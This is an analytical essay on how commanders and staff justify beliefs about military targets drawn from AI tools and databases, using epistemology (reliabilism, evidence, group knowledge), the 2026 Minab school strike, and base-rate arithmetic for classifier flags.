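Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified even if the believer has no reasons for it. In Alvin Goldman's well-known version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek apply this to computers under the name computational reliabilism. They hold that a scientist may believe the result of a simulation she cannot follow, provided that the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, they also require her to have reasons for thinking it reliable.

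They describe four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the code correctly carries out the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the world, as the developer did by running the program on known weapons stores. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree, so staff might run a second program on the warehouse. The third is a history of successful and failed uses. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source on its own.

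Durán and Formanek agree that each of these checks needs support of its own to be considered reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends. This is a smaller problem for a headquarters than for a philosopher, because the law requires staff to check only as far as is feasible.

Reliability is harder to define for a particular case. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, and some are more reliable than others. Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that a complete reliabilist theory must identify which type's reliability counts. When the analyst believed the program, she was believing it about a brick building, about a building that adjoins a house, and about a building in this town. The program might do well in one of these classes and badly in another. The narrowest class contains only this warehouse on this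 day, and in that class the program is either always right or always wrong.

Real systems vary in this way. Michael Alcorn and colleagues (2019) tested an image-recognition program on pictures of vehicles. It classified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions, but it misclassified 97 per cent of possible poses and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and concludes that a program may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. By his account, it succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best.

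One answer is to count only cases that resemble the one at hand. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly advised basing probabilities on the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the warehouse, this might mean the developer's tests on brick commercial buildings in towns. But the advice does not always pick out a single class. The program may have a good record on brick warehouses and a poor one on buildings that adjoin houses, and the developer may never have tested it on brick warehouses that adjoin houses. Someone then has to judge which resemblance matters more and give reasons for that judgement, so even a reliabilist needs reasons here.

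A program's accuracy does not always justify believing its results. Durán's example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. Using more than 1,850 identity photographs, they reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained the program on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original program had found a real pattern in the pictures. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that any particular person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, not on the distance between someone's eyes. He therefore judges a program's reliability by its connection with established knowledge, as well as by its technical performance and its acceptance by informed communities.

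This avoids an absurd result, but it changes the theory. If reliability were only a tendency to produce true results, a program that sorted new faces correctly would be reliable whatever criminologists thought. Durán also asks for some reason why the program should succeed. That requirement is easier to meet for weapons stores than for faces, because guards and wide loading doors have an obvious connection with storing weapons. But no image shows whether destroying a building would bring a military advantage.

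Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue against Durán and Formanek that reliability should be measured for the computer and the person together. Both contribute to the belief, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. In their example, a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Likewise, if the commander saw the score of 0.92 on her slide, she might mistake it for the probability that weapons were inside, but the analyst would not.

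Humphreys also worries about rare but serious errors. He thinks that if a program identified criminal suspects correctly almost every time but then accused one innocent person, that mistake might be enough for us to stop calling the program reliable. Schmidt and Blatt's account allows for this, because they require greater reliability where the moral stakes are higher.

Some philosophers argue that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake. In their example, someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and decides to pay in a cheque then. If little depends on the payment, we would say he knows the bank will be open, but if missing it would be disastrous, we might say he does not know until he has checked. Other philosophers reply that the stakes affect only what he should do, not what he knows. On either view, the commander has reason to check again.

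### Relying on experts and on software

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has that evidence. He discussed a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

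The commander may depend on her legal adviser for the law, since she knows his training and can question him. But his view of the facts comes from a two-page summary of the analyst's work, so his approval adds no evidence that there are weapons in the warehouse. She would be wrong to count his approval and the analyst's report as independent opinions about what the crates contain.

Hardwig's position need not excuse blind trust. Someone who lacks an expert's knowledge cannot easily tell a good expert from a bad one, but she can learn something indirectly by looking at the expert's record, asking a second expert, or seeing how the first responds to a hard question. These checks are all more difficult with software.

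Some philosophers treat a program's output as testimony, and the flag on the warehouse does have the form of a statement. Others reserve testimony for people, who can vouch for what they say and take responsibility if it is false. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque programs do not fit the usual account of trust in science. On that account, scientists who cannot check each other's work can still trust each other because they can hold each other accountable. Nobody can hold a program accountable, and if even its developers find it opaque, they cannot fully vouch for it.

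If Koskinen is right, the flag is more like an instrument reading, and the commander needs to know who vouches for it and what they are vouching for. The developer can vouch for its test results but not for the warehouse, which it has never examined. The officer who brought the program into service could vouch that it suits this region, but only if someone has checked.

All of this matters to the commander, although a reliabilist may reply that the program only has to be usually right. She cannot observe its reliability directly and has to learn about it from other people. Schmidt and Blatt therefore give an important role to certifiers, independent bodies that test systems against recognised standards. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a description of the system's main parts, its design choices and the problems its developers expect. They should also test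 the system together with its users, since reliability depends on both.

Schmidt and Blatt think that people in liberal democracies can usually trust certifiers because public scrutiny can expose misconduct. It is doubtful whether this would work for weapons and targeting software, because armed forces keep many of the relevant details secret. An inspector with the right security clearance could still examine the program, but outsiders would be less likely to discover a poor inspection.

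### Evidence about a group and evidence about this target

Even a program with a well-tested record may provide the wrong kind of evidence. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a woman whom a weaving taxi forces off the road at night. She does not see its colour. Six of the ten taxis in town that night were red and belonged to one company, and the other four were green and belonged to its rival. A red taxi therefore more likely than not caused the crash, and civil courts often require no more proof than that. Yet most people think a court should not find against the red company on those figures alone. They would feel differently if a witness had seen a red taxi, even a witness known to make mistakes.

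Thomson argues that the witness's report has the right causal connection with the fact at issue. If the taxi was red, its redness helps to explain why the witness says so. She calls evidence with this connection individualised evidence. The number of red taxis in town has no such connection with the crash. That number also fails Nozick's test, since it would have been the same if a green taxi had caused the crash.

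The puzzle applies to so-called signature strikes, in which American forces have reportedly attacked people because their conduct fitted a profile, without specific intelligence about them. Robert Greenleaf Brice argued in 2016, on the Blog of the APA, that such strikes rest on belief rather than knowledge. He lists signs such as attending a certain mosque, associating with particular people and being of a certain age, and considers them far too weak to meet the "near certainty" that the US government said it required before a strike.

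The law does not require knowledge, but the signs Brice lists are poor grounds even for believing that a man is a fighter. He relied partly on press accounts for them because the government had not published its criteria. A man of 25 is the same age whether he is a fighter or a baker, so his age is evidence only about a group he belongs to. If he visits a launching site before every rocket attack, the visits are evidence about him, because his being a fighter would explain them. A profile may combine both kinds of sign in one score, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it comes from his age.

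The warehouse's score has the same weakness. If it comes mainly from the building's size, roof and access road, it would be much the same even if nobody had ever stored weapons there. The video of men carrying crates is individualised evidence, though it would be stronger if it showed what the crates held.

Critics of Thomson's distinction reply that all evidence is probabilistic. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that we believe eyewitnesses because people generally see well enough in such conditions, and that this is also a generalisation about a group. Suppose that 95 of every 100 men in a camp are fighters, and that nothing distinguishes one man from another. Attacking any one of them carries a 5 per cent chance of killing a civilian. Suppose also that an eyewitness report identifying a particular man as a fighter leaves a 10 per cent chance that he is a civilian. A commander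 who insisted on eyewitnesses would expect to kill ten civilians in 100 strikes instead of five, and it is hard to see how the better kind of evidence could justify the five extra deaths.

The example shows that individualised evidence does not always lead to fewer mistakes, but there are other reasons to want it. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) point out that people have less reason to obey the law if courts convict on statistics alone, because their conduct then makes little difference to the verdict. Similarly, a civilian who is on a target list because of his age and the mosque he attends cannot get off it by staying out of the fighting.

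The duty of verification is another reason not to rely on the figure alone. If a commander can watch one man in the camp for another day without risk, she must still do so despite the 95 per cent figure.

### Devitt's proposal for weapons

People who regard all evidence as probabilistic often adopt Bayesian epistemology, which replaces belief with credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that changes as evidence arrives. Devitt combines this approach with virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities of the knower, and uses the result to propose standards for designing autonomous weapons. She wants to help states carry out the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Her chapter does not try to settle whether such weapons are ethical.

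She takes her account of ability from Ernest Sosa, who compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. A skilled archer's shot that hits the bullseye because of a gust of wind is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge". "Reflective knowledge" also requires the knower to understand how the belief came about and how it fits with everything else they know.

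Devitt imagines three kinds of machine. One built on virtue epistemology alone would act only when it knows, which would limit it to narrow tasks. Her example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships. Before firing, it checks whether an object is getting closer, could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and is travelling at a speed within set limits. A purely Bayesian machine would act on rational degrees of belief that may fall short of knowledge, as a driverless supply lorry does when it chooses the route least likely to cause a collision.

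Her own proposal combines the two. A drone could navigate and classify camera images using credences alone, but it would need reflective knowledge, with appropriate human input and control, before it used lethal force. In the warehouse case, the drone could search the town for vans on weak evidence. Before an attack, the drone and its operators would have to take into account how old the images were and whether conditions in the town resembled those in the tests.

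The proposal sets the strictest requirement where a mistake would do the most harm. But knowledge requires truth, and neither a machine nor a person can tell from the evidence alone whether a well-supported belief is true. Engineers therefore cannot program a drone to attack only when it knows. They can only give it measurable substitutes, such as a minimum credence and a check for unfamiliar conditions, and a drone that passes every check may still be wrong. In practice, the proposal requires only a very well-supported belief, though that requirement may still be worth having.

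Devitt suggests that future weapons might achieve reflective knowledge through layers of probabilistic models, in which higher layers represent general principles that constrain the lower ones. But extra layers would not help if they all learned from the same unrepresentative images. She also considers the Phalanx safe because she believes only man-made offensive weapons could meet its criteria, but a friendly aircraft returning low and fast might meet them too.

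She leaves open how competent a weapon must be before anyone should use it. She expects people to demand far more competence from it than from a soldier in the same conditions, because one fault could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

### What a headquarters knows together

Information in a headquarters is spread among several people. Suppose the weapons have gone and the warehouse has become a school. The analyst knows this and knows that no armed force uses the building, but she has not studied the law and assumes the earlier approval still stands. The legal adviser knows that a school not in military use may not be attacked, but he has not heard that the warehouse is now a school. The commander does not know about the change or the rule.

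Logicians would say that the group has distributed knowledge that the strike is unlawful. They represent a person's knowledge by the situations that her information does not rule out. Let W₁ be the set of situations that the first person cannot rule out, W₂ the set for the second person, and so on. A person knows a statement p if p is true in every situation in her set. A group of n people has distributed knowledge of p if p is true in every situation that none of them can rule out:

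W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ ⊆ [p]

Here [p] is the set of all situations in which p is true, and ∩ denotes the situations that the sets have in common.

The school case involves three yes-or-no questions: whether the building is a school, whether it is in military use, and whether a strike on it is lawful. The possible answers give eight situations. The analyst can answer the first two questions, which leaves her with two situations. The adviser can rule out only one of the eight, in which the building is a school that is not in military use and a strike on it is lawful.

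| Whose information | Situations left open | Situations in which the strike is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 2 | 1 |
| Legal adviser | 7 | 3 |
| Commander | 8 | 4 |
| All three pooled | 1 | 0 |

Each person's information is compatible with at least one situation in which the strike is lawful, but their combined information is compatible with only one situation, in which the strike is unlawful. Two messages would be enough to stop the attack. The analyst could tell the adviser about the school, and the adviser could then conclude that the strike is unlawful and tell the commander. If nobody tells the adviser about the school, the strike goes ahead.

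The definition of distributed knowledge ignores the effort of pooling information and the chance that people will miss what follows from it. It therefore describes what a group could in principle work out, even if nobody ever acts on it. It can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the staff had distributed knowledge that the strike was unlawful, they had collected enough information to establish this but failed to share it or put it together. If they lacked that knowledge, the investigator should examine how they gathered intelligence.

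Other writers think that an organisation can itself know things. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a navigation team fixed the position of a US Navy ship. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another recorded them, and a plotter drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. No sailor did the whole calculation, so Hutchins attributed it to the team and its instruments together. In the school case, the staff have all the pieces of information, but nobody has combined them.

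The philosopher Alexander Bird argues that a group can know something that no living member knows. He imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery that everyone later forgets. Bird thinks the scientific community still knows it, because a researcher who needed it could find it in the journals. He says a group can know something only if it has ways to produce statements, filter out false ones, and use the results in action or further inquiry.

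By that standard, a headquarters with good procedures might have known that the original warehouse was a weapons store, even if no one person held all the evidence. If the analyst keeps her discovery of the school to herself, the headquarters does not know about it. If she records it in the target folder, Bird's account suggests that the headquarters does know, even if the commander orders the strike without opening the folder.

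Jennifer Lackey objects that Bird's view separates knowledge from action, since a group cannot act on something that none of its members is aware of. Bird's defenders can reply that an individual may also know a date and fail to recall it when she needs it. This reply is persuasive when the information is in a folder that staff normally read before a strike, but much less so when it is in one frame among thousands of hours of video.

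### Duties about how combatants form their beliefs

Philosophers of war often discuss examples in which everyone agrees on the facts. *Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory* (2020) argues that they should pay more attention to where combatants' information comes from. It cites the philosopher Holly M. Smith, who holds that a military leader has a duty to investigate before she acts. If her lieutenants recommend bombing a compound, she must first find out whether it houses enemy soldiers and whether it houses innocent civilians.

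A commander can rarely investigate alone, because her organisation's procedures and equipment largely determine which facts reach her. Her duty to investigate therefore includes asking how the organisation obtained its information and what it may have left out. French similarly argues that people who use AI systems in military roles have an obligation to check that the systems work, just as infantry soldiers check their weapons. The commander's staff have duties too. In the school case, the analyst should have reported what she had seen, and the commander should have asked whether anything had changed since approval.

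Better information may also require more surveillance. From at least 2007, the US-led coalition in Iraq collected biometric data (physical measurements that identify individuals) to track insurgents. The US Army recognised that the records could serve as a "hit list" if one of the sides in Iraq's sectarian conflict obtained them. The United States kept the records after it withdrew its forces.

*Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory* warns that this reasoning has no obvious limit. Killing an innocent person is worse than invading someone's privacy, so almost any surveillance could seem justified if it might prevent a mistaken strike. Another drone flight over the warehouse would also film the family next door, but that is a small intrusion when their lives may depend on it. It is much harder to justify keeping a permanent file on everyone in the town in case it helps with a future strike.

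## Assembling the facts about a target

A commander investigating a target starts with its file, which other people have compiled, sometimes over many years. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, the law does not require those who plan an attack to know the objective at first hand, but it does require them to check seriously that their information is accurate.

Lawyers have written at length about how certain an attacker must be, but much less about how intelligence helps anyone reach that certainty. Loren Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, tries to fill this gap in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025). (IHL is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict.) Voss argues that commanders must understand how analysts reach their assessments, because otherwise they cannot tell when to ask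 for more.

### How facts enter the file

American and NATO staff develop a target in three stages. In the basic stage, analysts enter a description of the object in a database. In the intermediate stage, they add its significance and the documents that support the description, for the validation board. Specialists choose an exact aim point only in the advanced stage, after validation. The claim that a building is a weapons store therefore enters the file early, and much of the later work concerns how to hit the building. Staff can choose a precise aim point for a building that someone misdescribed years earlier.

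Voss goes through the main types of intelligence and the weaknesses of each. Her points apply to the warehouse as follows.

| Type of source | What it could show about the warehouse | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial and satellite images | Men carrying crates through the side door | What the crates hold, and whatever has happened since |
| Intercepted communications | Someone expected a delivery in the street | Whether the speaker was right |
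| Electronic emissions | A military radar operating nearby | The contents of a building that emits nothing |
| Human sources | What an informant saw inside | Whether the informant is honest |
| Public sources | A furniture firm's website | Whether the enemy planted it |

Because types of intelligence have different weaknesses, Voss recommends checking an identification with a different type from the one that first suggested it. The analyst's intercepted phone call provides such a check for the warehouse, though it mentions only the street. The program's match came from the same drone video, so it doesn't count as a second type of intelligence.

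The wording of a file can also mislead. Under American intelligence standards, "likely" includes probabilities as low as 55 per cent. A building described as "likely" a weapons store may therefore barely satisfy Norway's "more likely than not" and fall far short of a threshold of 0.9. "High confidence", the phrase in the legal adviser's summary, describes how sure the analyst is of her assessment, although Voss notes that analysts sometimes mix the two scales and that operations staff have used other terms.

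Summaries make this worse. Voss cites Richards Heuer, who wrote a standard work on the psychology of intelligence analysis, for the finding that people either fully accept or fully reject evidence of uncertain reliability. If an analyst writes that the crates probably held rockets, the file may describe a rocket store two summaries later.

Some facts are missing from a target file because nobody looked for them. Armed forces have fewer drones and satellites than they want, so American commanders set priorities for what to collect. Voss reports that these priorities usually concern the enemy's forces and plans, and rarely civilian objects. A file may therefore include a detailed plan of a barracks but omit the clinic beside it.

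### Why records go out of date

The main American database of potential targets, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter changes by hand. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that in the mid-2010s some of the data on places that had long been a low priority, such as Syria, was 10 or 20 years old, and that intelligence staff worked double shifts to update it. It also reported that when relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the United States began to update several thousand old targets there, and that the critical ones alone took more than a year.

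In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB could not meet current needs. The Pentagon plans to replace it with MARS, a more automated system, but the change is years behind schedule. A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

The age of the information in a record can be hard to determine. A record may have one date for a photograph, another for the analyst's interpretation of it, and a third for the latest edit. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a street name today, the record has today's date, but the photograph may be seven years old.

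A record can also be wrong from the beginning. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because none of the military or intelligence databases that staff used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. To find the mistake, someone would have had to check the databases against the city itself, because comparing them with one another could not have exposed it.

### What merged databases can and cannot show

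The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs so that military staff can plan and coordinate operations in one place. It is broader than Project Maven, the image-recognition programme whose results it typically includes.

Any system that merges records first has to work out which of them describe the same place, for example by matching coordinates. It can then alert an analyst if one record describes a naval barracks and another describes a school at the same location. It can also flag every target whose latest image is older than a chosen limit. But someone has to build these checks and set the limit, and the software can compare only the data it receives. It has no access to a note in an unconnected system, and it cannot detect a new wall without a picture of it. If five databases copied their entry from a sixth, the screen may show six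 sources in agreement when there is only one.

People may then treat the absence of a warning as good news. Whether they should depends on how likely a warning would have been. Suppose the staff think there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy has emptied a weapons store since the last video, and their screen shows no report of this. Let c be the chance that such a report would have reached the screen if the weapons had gone, and assume that nobody files a false one. The chance that the store is empty, given that no report has appeared, is

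0.2(1 − c) / [0.2(1 − c) + 0.8]

If observers are nearby and have good connections, c might be 0.9, and the chance falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If hardly anyone is watching, or the observers' notes go into a separate system, c might be 0.05, and the chance falls only to about 19 per cent. The silence is then almost no evidence, though the staff see the same screen in both cases.

Analysts should work out which information is missing and lower their confidence accordingly, but they generally don't, a habit that Voss describes and Heuer called "out of sight, out of mind". Before an air strike at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, a partner force gave assurances that there were no civilians in the area, American troops reported seeing none, and drone video showed none. The strike killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the source. Failing to see civilians was weak evidence that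 none were there, because the observers might easily have missed them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not published it by late September. The public knew its detailed findings only through unnamed officials quoted by Bloomberg, chiefly in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

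That report gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, but there is no final count. Bloomberg's June report had estimated nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media put the total at 168, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. UN investigators counted at least 178 civilian deaths across this strike and another at Lamerd, where 22 people died, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. A document from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to more than 170 dead schoolchildren, far more children than in the other counts.

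The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported by the Air Force Times, shows that a wall was built between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016. Bloomberg reports that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. The Guard's naval installation was still in use less than 100 yards away.

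In 2019, at least one American intelligence analyst examining possible targets noticed that the site had changed and wrote remarks about it in a digital tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, and the remarks never reached commanders. The United States thus had distributed knowledge that the record was wrong, but the people who used the record did not know this. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but no one corrected the database.

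The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using images last updated seven years earlier. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that these images did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial picture from 2018, because an image from about 2019 should have shown the same pitch and walls. Perhaps the military's images were older than reported or too poor to show the markings, or perhaps nobody looked closely. If nobody looked closely, a rule that flagged old images would have addressed only part of the problem.

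In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's navy was high on the target list. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

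People still reviewed it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally take part in these reviews. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. A later reviewer could take the earlier approvals as further support for that classification, even though they all depended on the same entry.

Target vetting, an optional check in American doctrine, might also have helped. Officials review the intelligence behind a target, looking at new images and at any disagreement over what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, so it either left out the school or vetted it without correcting the error.

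The second safeguard is the No-Strike List, but MIDB is the national database for both no-strike lists and target lists. If a school's only entry in MIDB describes a naval facility, a search for protected places will probably not find the school.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although a Centcom memo opposing the cuts had listed 16 specialists. Officials also blamed the lack of review on a decision to keep the team out of planning.

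Bloomberg considers it unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school. But specialists who map the civilians in an area have a reason to search for schools, while staff confirming a naval base may not.

### What Maven contributed

According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people who knew the company's contracts said the government retained primary responsibility for the data, but users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract.

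Both accounts could be true. The software may have done everything the contract required while staff relied on a check it did not perform. If they believed that Maven looked for stale records, they would have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that the records were current. In the earlier calculation, they would have assumed that c was high when it may have been close to zero.

Palantir has since built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. Without figures for how many errors the functions miss, outsiders cannot judge how well they work. The functions also cannot find a contradiction with notes like the one from 2019 if those notes remain in a separate tool. Some targeting experts would like automated checks against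 public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon began a project of this kind in June 2026.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI sped faulty intelligence into decisions at an unprecedented rate, with fewer opportunities to verify it, even if AI did not necessarily create that intelligence. Bloomberg's account partly supports this. Staff in past conflicts spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

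But staff had spent some of those hours judging how well each target served the operation's aims, which would not have revealed a playground. They had also reviewed the building several times in earlier years, without the same hurry, and had missed the error. The Belgrade embassy bombing shows that a slower process could also miss bad records. So the old record and the missing link probably mattered more than the software. Speed mattered because it left staff less time to discover either problem and gave them so many other targets to check.

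### The UN finding and the American response

On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. The mission found no evidence of military use at the school. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. If so, individuation succeeded, since the missiles hit the building on the list, and the error was about what that building was.

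The mission's explanation differs from that of Bloomberg's sources. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an uncorrected entry for a naval facility. Planners could have had both pieces of information, but they need different checks. A recent photograph can show that a base has become a school, but confirming a report that a commander is there requires a fresh source who knows his whereabouts.

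The two accounts also differ on what the Americans believed. The mission found that the United States directed the strikes while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, but according to the reported Pentagon findings, reviewers were highly confident in the target's classification as military. Some people in the chain may have known that the records were unreliable while others trusted them. Publishing the inquiry could help settle this.

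The report is not legally binding. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly rejected it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. In July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. That same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

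### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

To find out what software contributed to a strike, an investigator needs a record of the software's use. On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His brother said it hit a parked car a few metres from him.

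That month, Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death in the strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), based on a joint investigation with The Independent, identified the victim as al-Rawi. Airwars, a conflict monitor, obtained a letter of condolence that the Pentagon had sent to his family in January 2025, which did not explain how he had died.

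A Centcom spokesperson, asked whether AI had caused the error, first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. The United States has acknowledged the death, and a senior official has acknowledged that AI was used in that night's operation, but Centcom has not confirmed that it was used in this strike.

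Even if it did, the software may not have made a mistake. Al-Rawi was standing near the car, so the program could have identified the intended target correctly while someone failed to notice a bystander. Without a record of what the program flagged and who checked it, nobody can tell which of these happened. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that investigated the technology used in choosing the target.

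The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven, has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. The notice will help later investigators only if it stays attached when someone copies the product into a target folder, then into a summary and a slide.

### Questions to ask about a file

Voss recommends that decision-makers ask how accurate each piece of intelligence is, what else could explain it, and what further evidence might support or disprove it. She also recommends reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals, and whenever fresh information arrives. With Minab and al-Qaim in mind, the commander in charge of the warehouse strike could put these questions to her staff:

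- When did anyone last observe the building itself? The answer should be the date of the video, not the date on which someone last edited the folder.
- How quickly could the important facts change? Turning a barracks into a school takes months, but a few vans can empty a weapons store in a night. A video that is six days old may be recent enough for the first and too old for the second.
- Which original observations support the claim that this is a weapons store? Here they are the drone video and one phone call, not the program's score or the adviser's approval.
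- Which parts of the file came from software, and what data did the software use?
- Which relevant databases and notes have the staff not searched, and does any automated check cover them? Someone should confirm with the supplier or the system's administrators what the software actually checks.
- If the building had become civilian, who would have noticed, and how would their report have reached this file?
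- Has anyone looked specifically for civilians, including in public sources such as maps and websites?
- What else could explain the evidence, and what would the staff expect to see if that explanation were true?

The last question matters even when the information is fresh. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after staff mistook an aid worker for a member of Islamic State. They had followed his car that day and told the officer with authority to strike that they were "beyond reasonably certain" it matched the threat. The Air Force's inspector general later found that they had misinterpreted what they saw, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. In the warehouse case, the analyst could guard against this bias by asking what the video would show if the crates held furniture,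 and then looking for those signs, such as chairs.

Staff cannot investigate every target with equal care, especially when a headquarters plans 1,000 strikes for one day. They can check fixed buildings with old records first, because a building will still be there after another day of checking. If the commander's staff cannot answer one of her questions about the warehouse, she has two days to send a drone, ask for a different type of intelligence, or take the building off the list.

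## Measuring how far a machine's identification can be trusted

In tests on buildings with known contents, the program that flagged the warehouse flagged 90 of every 100 real weapons stores, so its developer could truthfully call it "90 per cent accurate". But the commander needs to know how likely a flagged building is to be a weapons store, and that likelihood can be very different from 90 per cent.

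### What a flag is worth

The program's sensitivity, the share of weapons stores that it flags, was 90 per cent in the tests. Its false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that it flags, was 5 per cent. The commander also needs the base rate, the share of all screened buildings that are weapons stores. Together these three figures determine the positive predictive value, the share of flagged buildings that are weapons stores.

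Suppose the program screens a region with 10,000 buildings, 500 of which are weapons stores. For simplicity, assume every weapons store is a lawful target and every other building is civilian.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons stores | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Civilian buildings | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged buildings are weapons stores, so the positive predictive value is 48.6 per cent. A flagged building is slightly more likely to be civilian than military. The region has 19 civilian buildings for every weapons store, so even a 5 per cent error rate produces more false flags than true ones. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

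positive predictive value = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

Doctors face the same problem. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives 1 per cent of healthy people a positive result. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease. Ignoring how rare the disease is when judging a positive result is known as the base-rate fallacy.

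Overall accuracy, which developers also like to quote, is no better a measure. The program classifies 9,475 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, or 94.75 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 95 per cent correctly.

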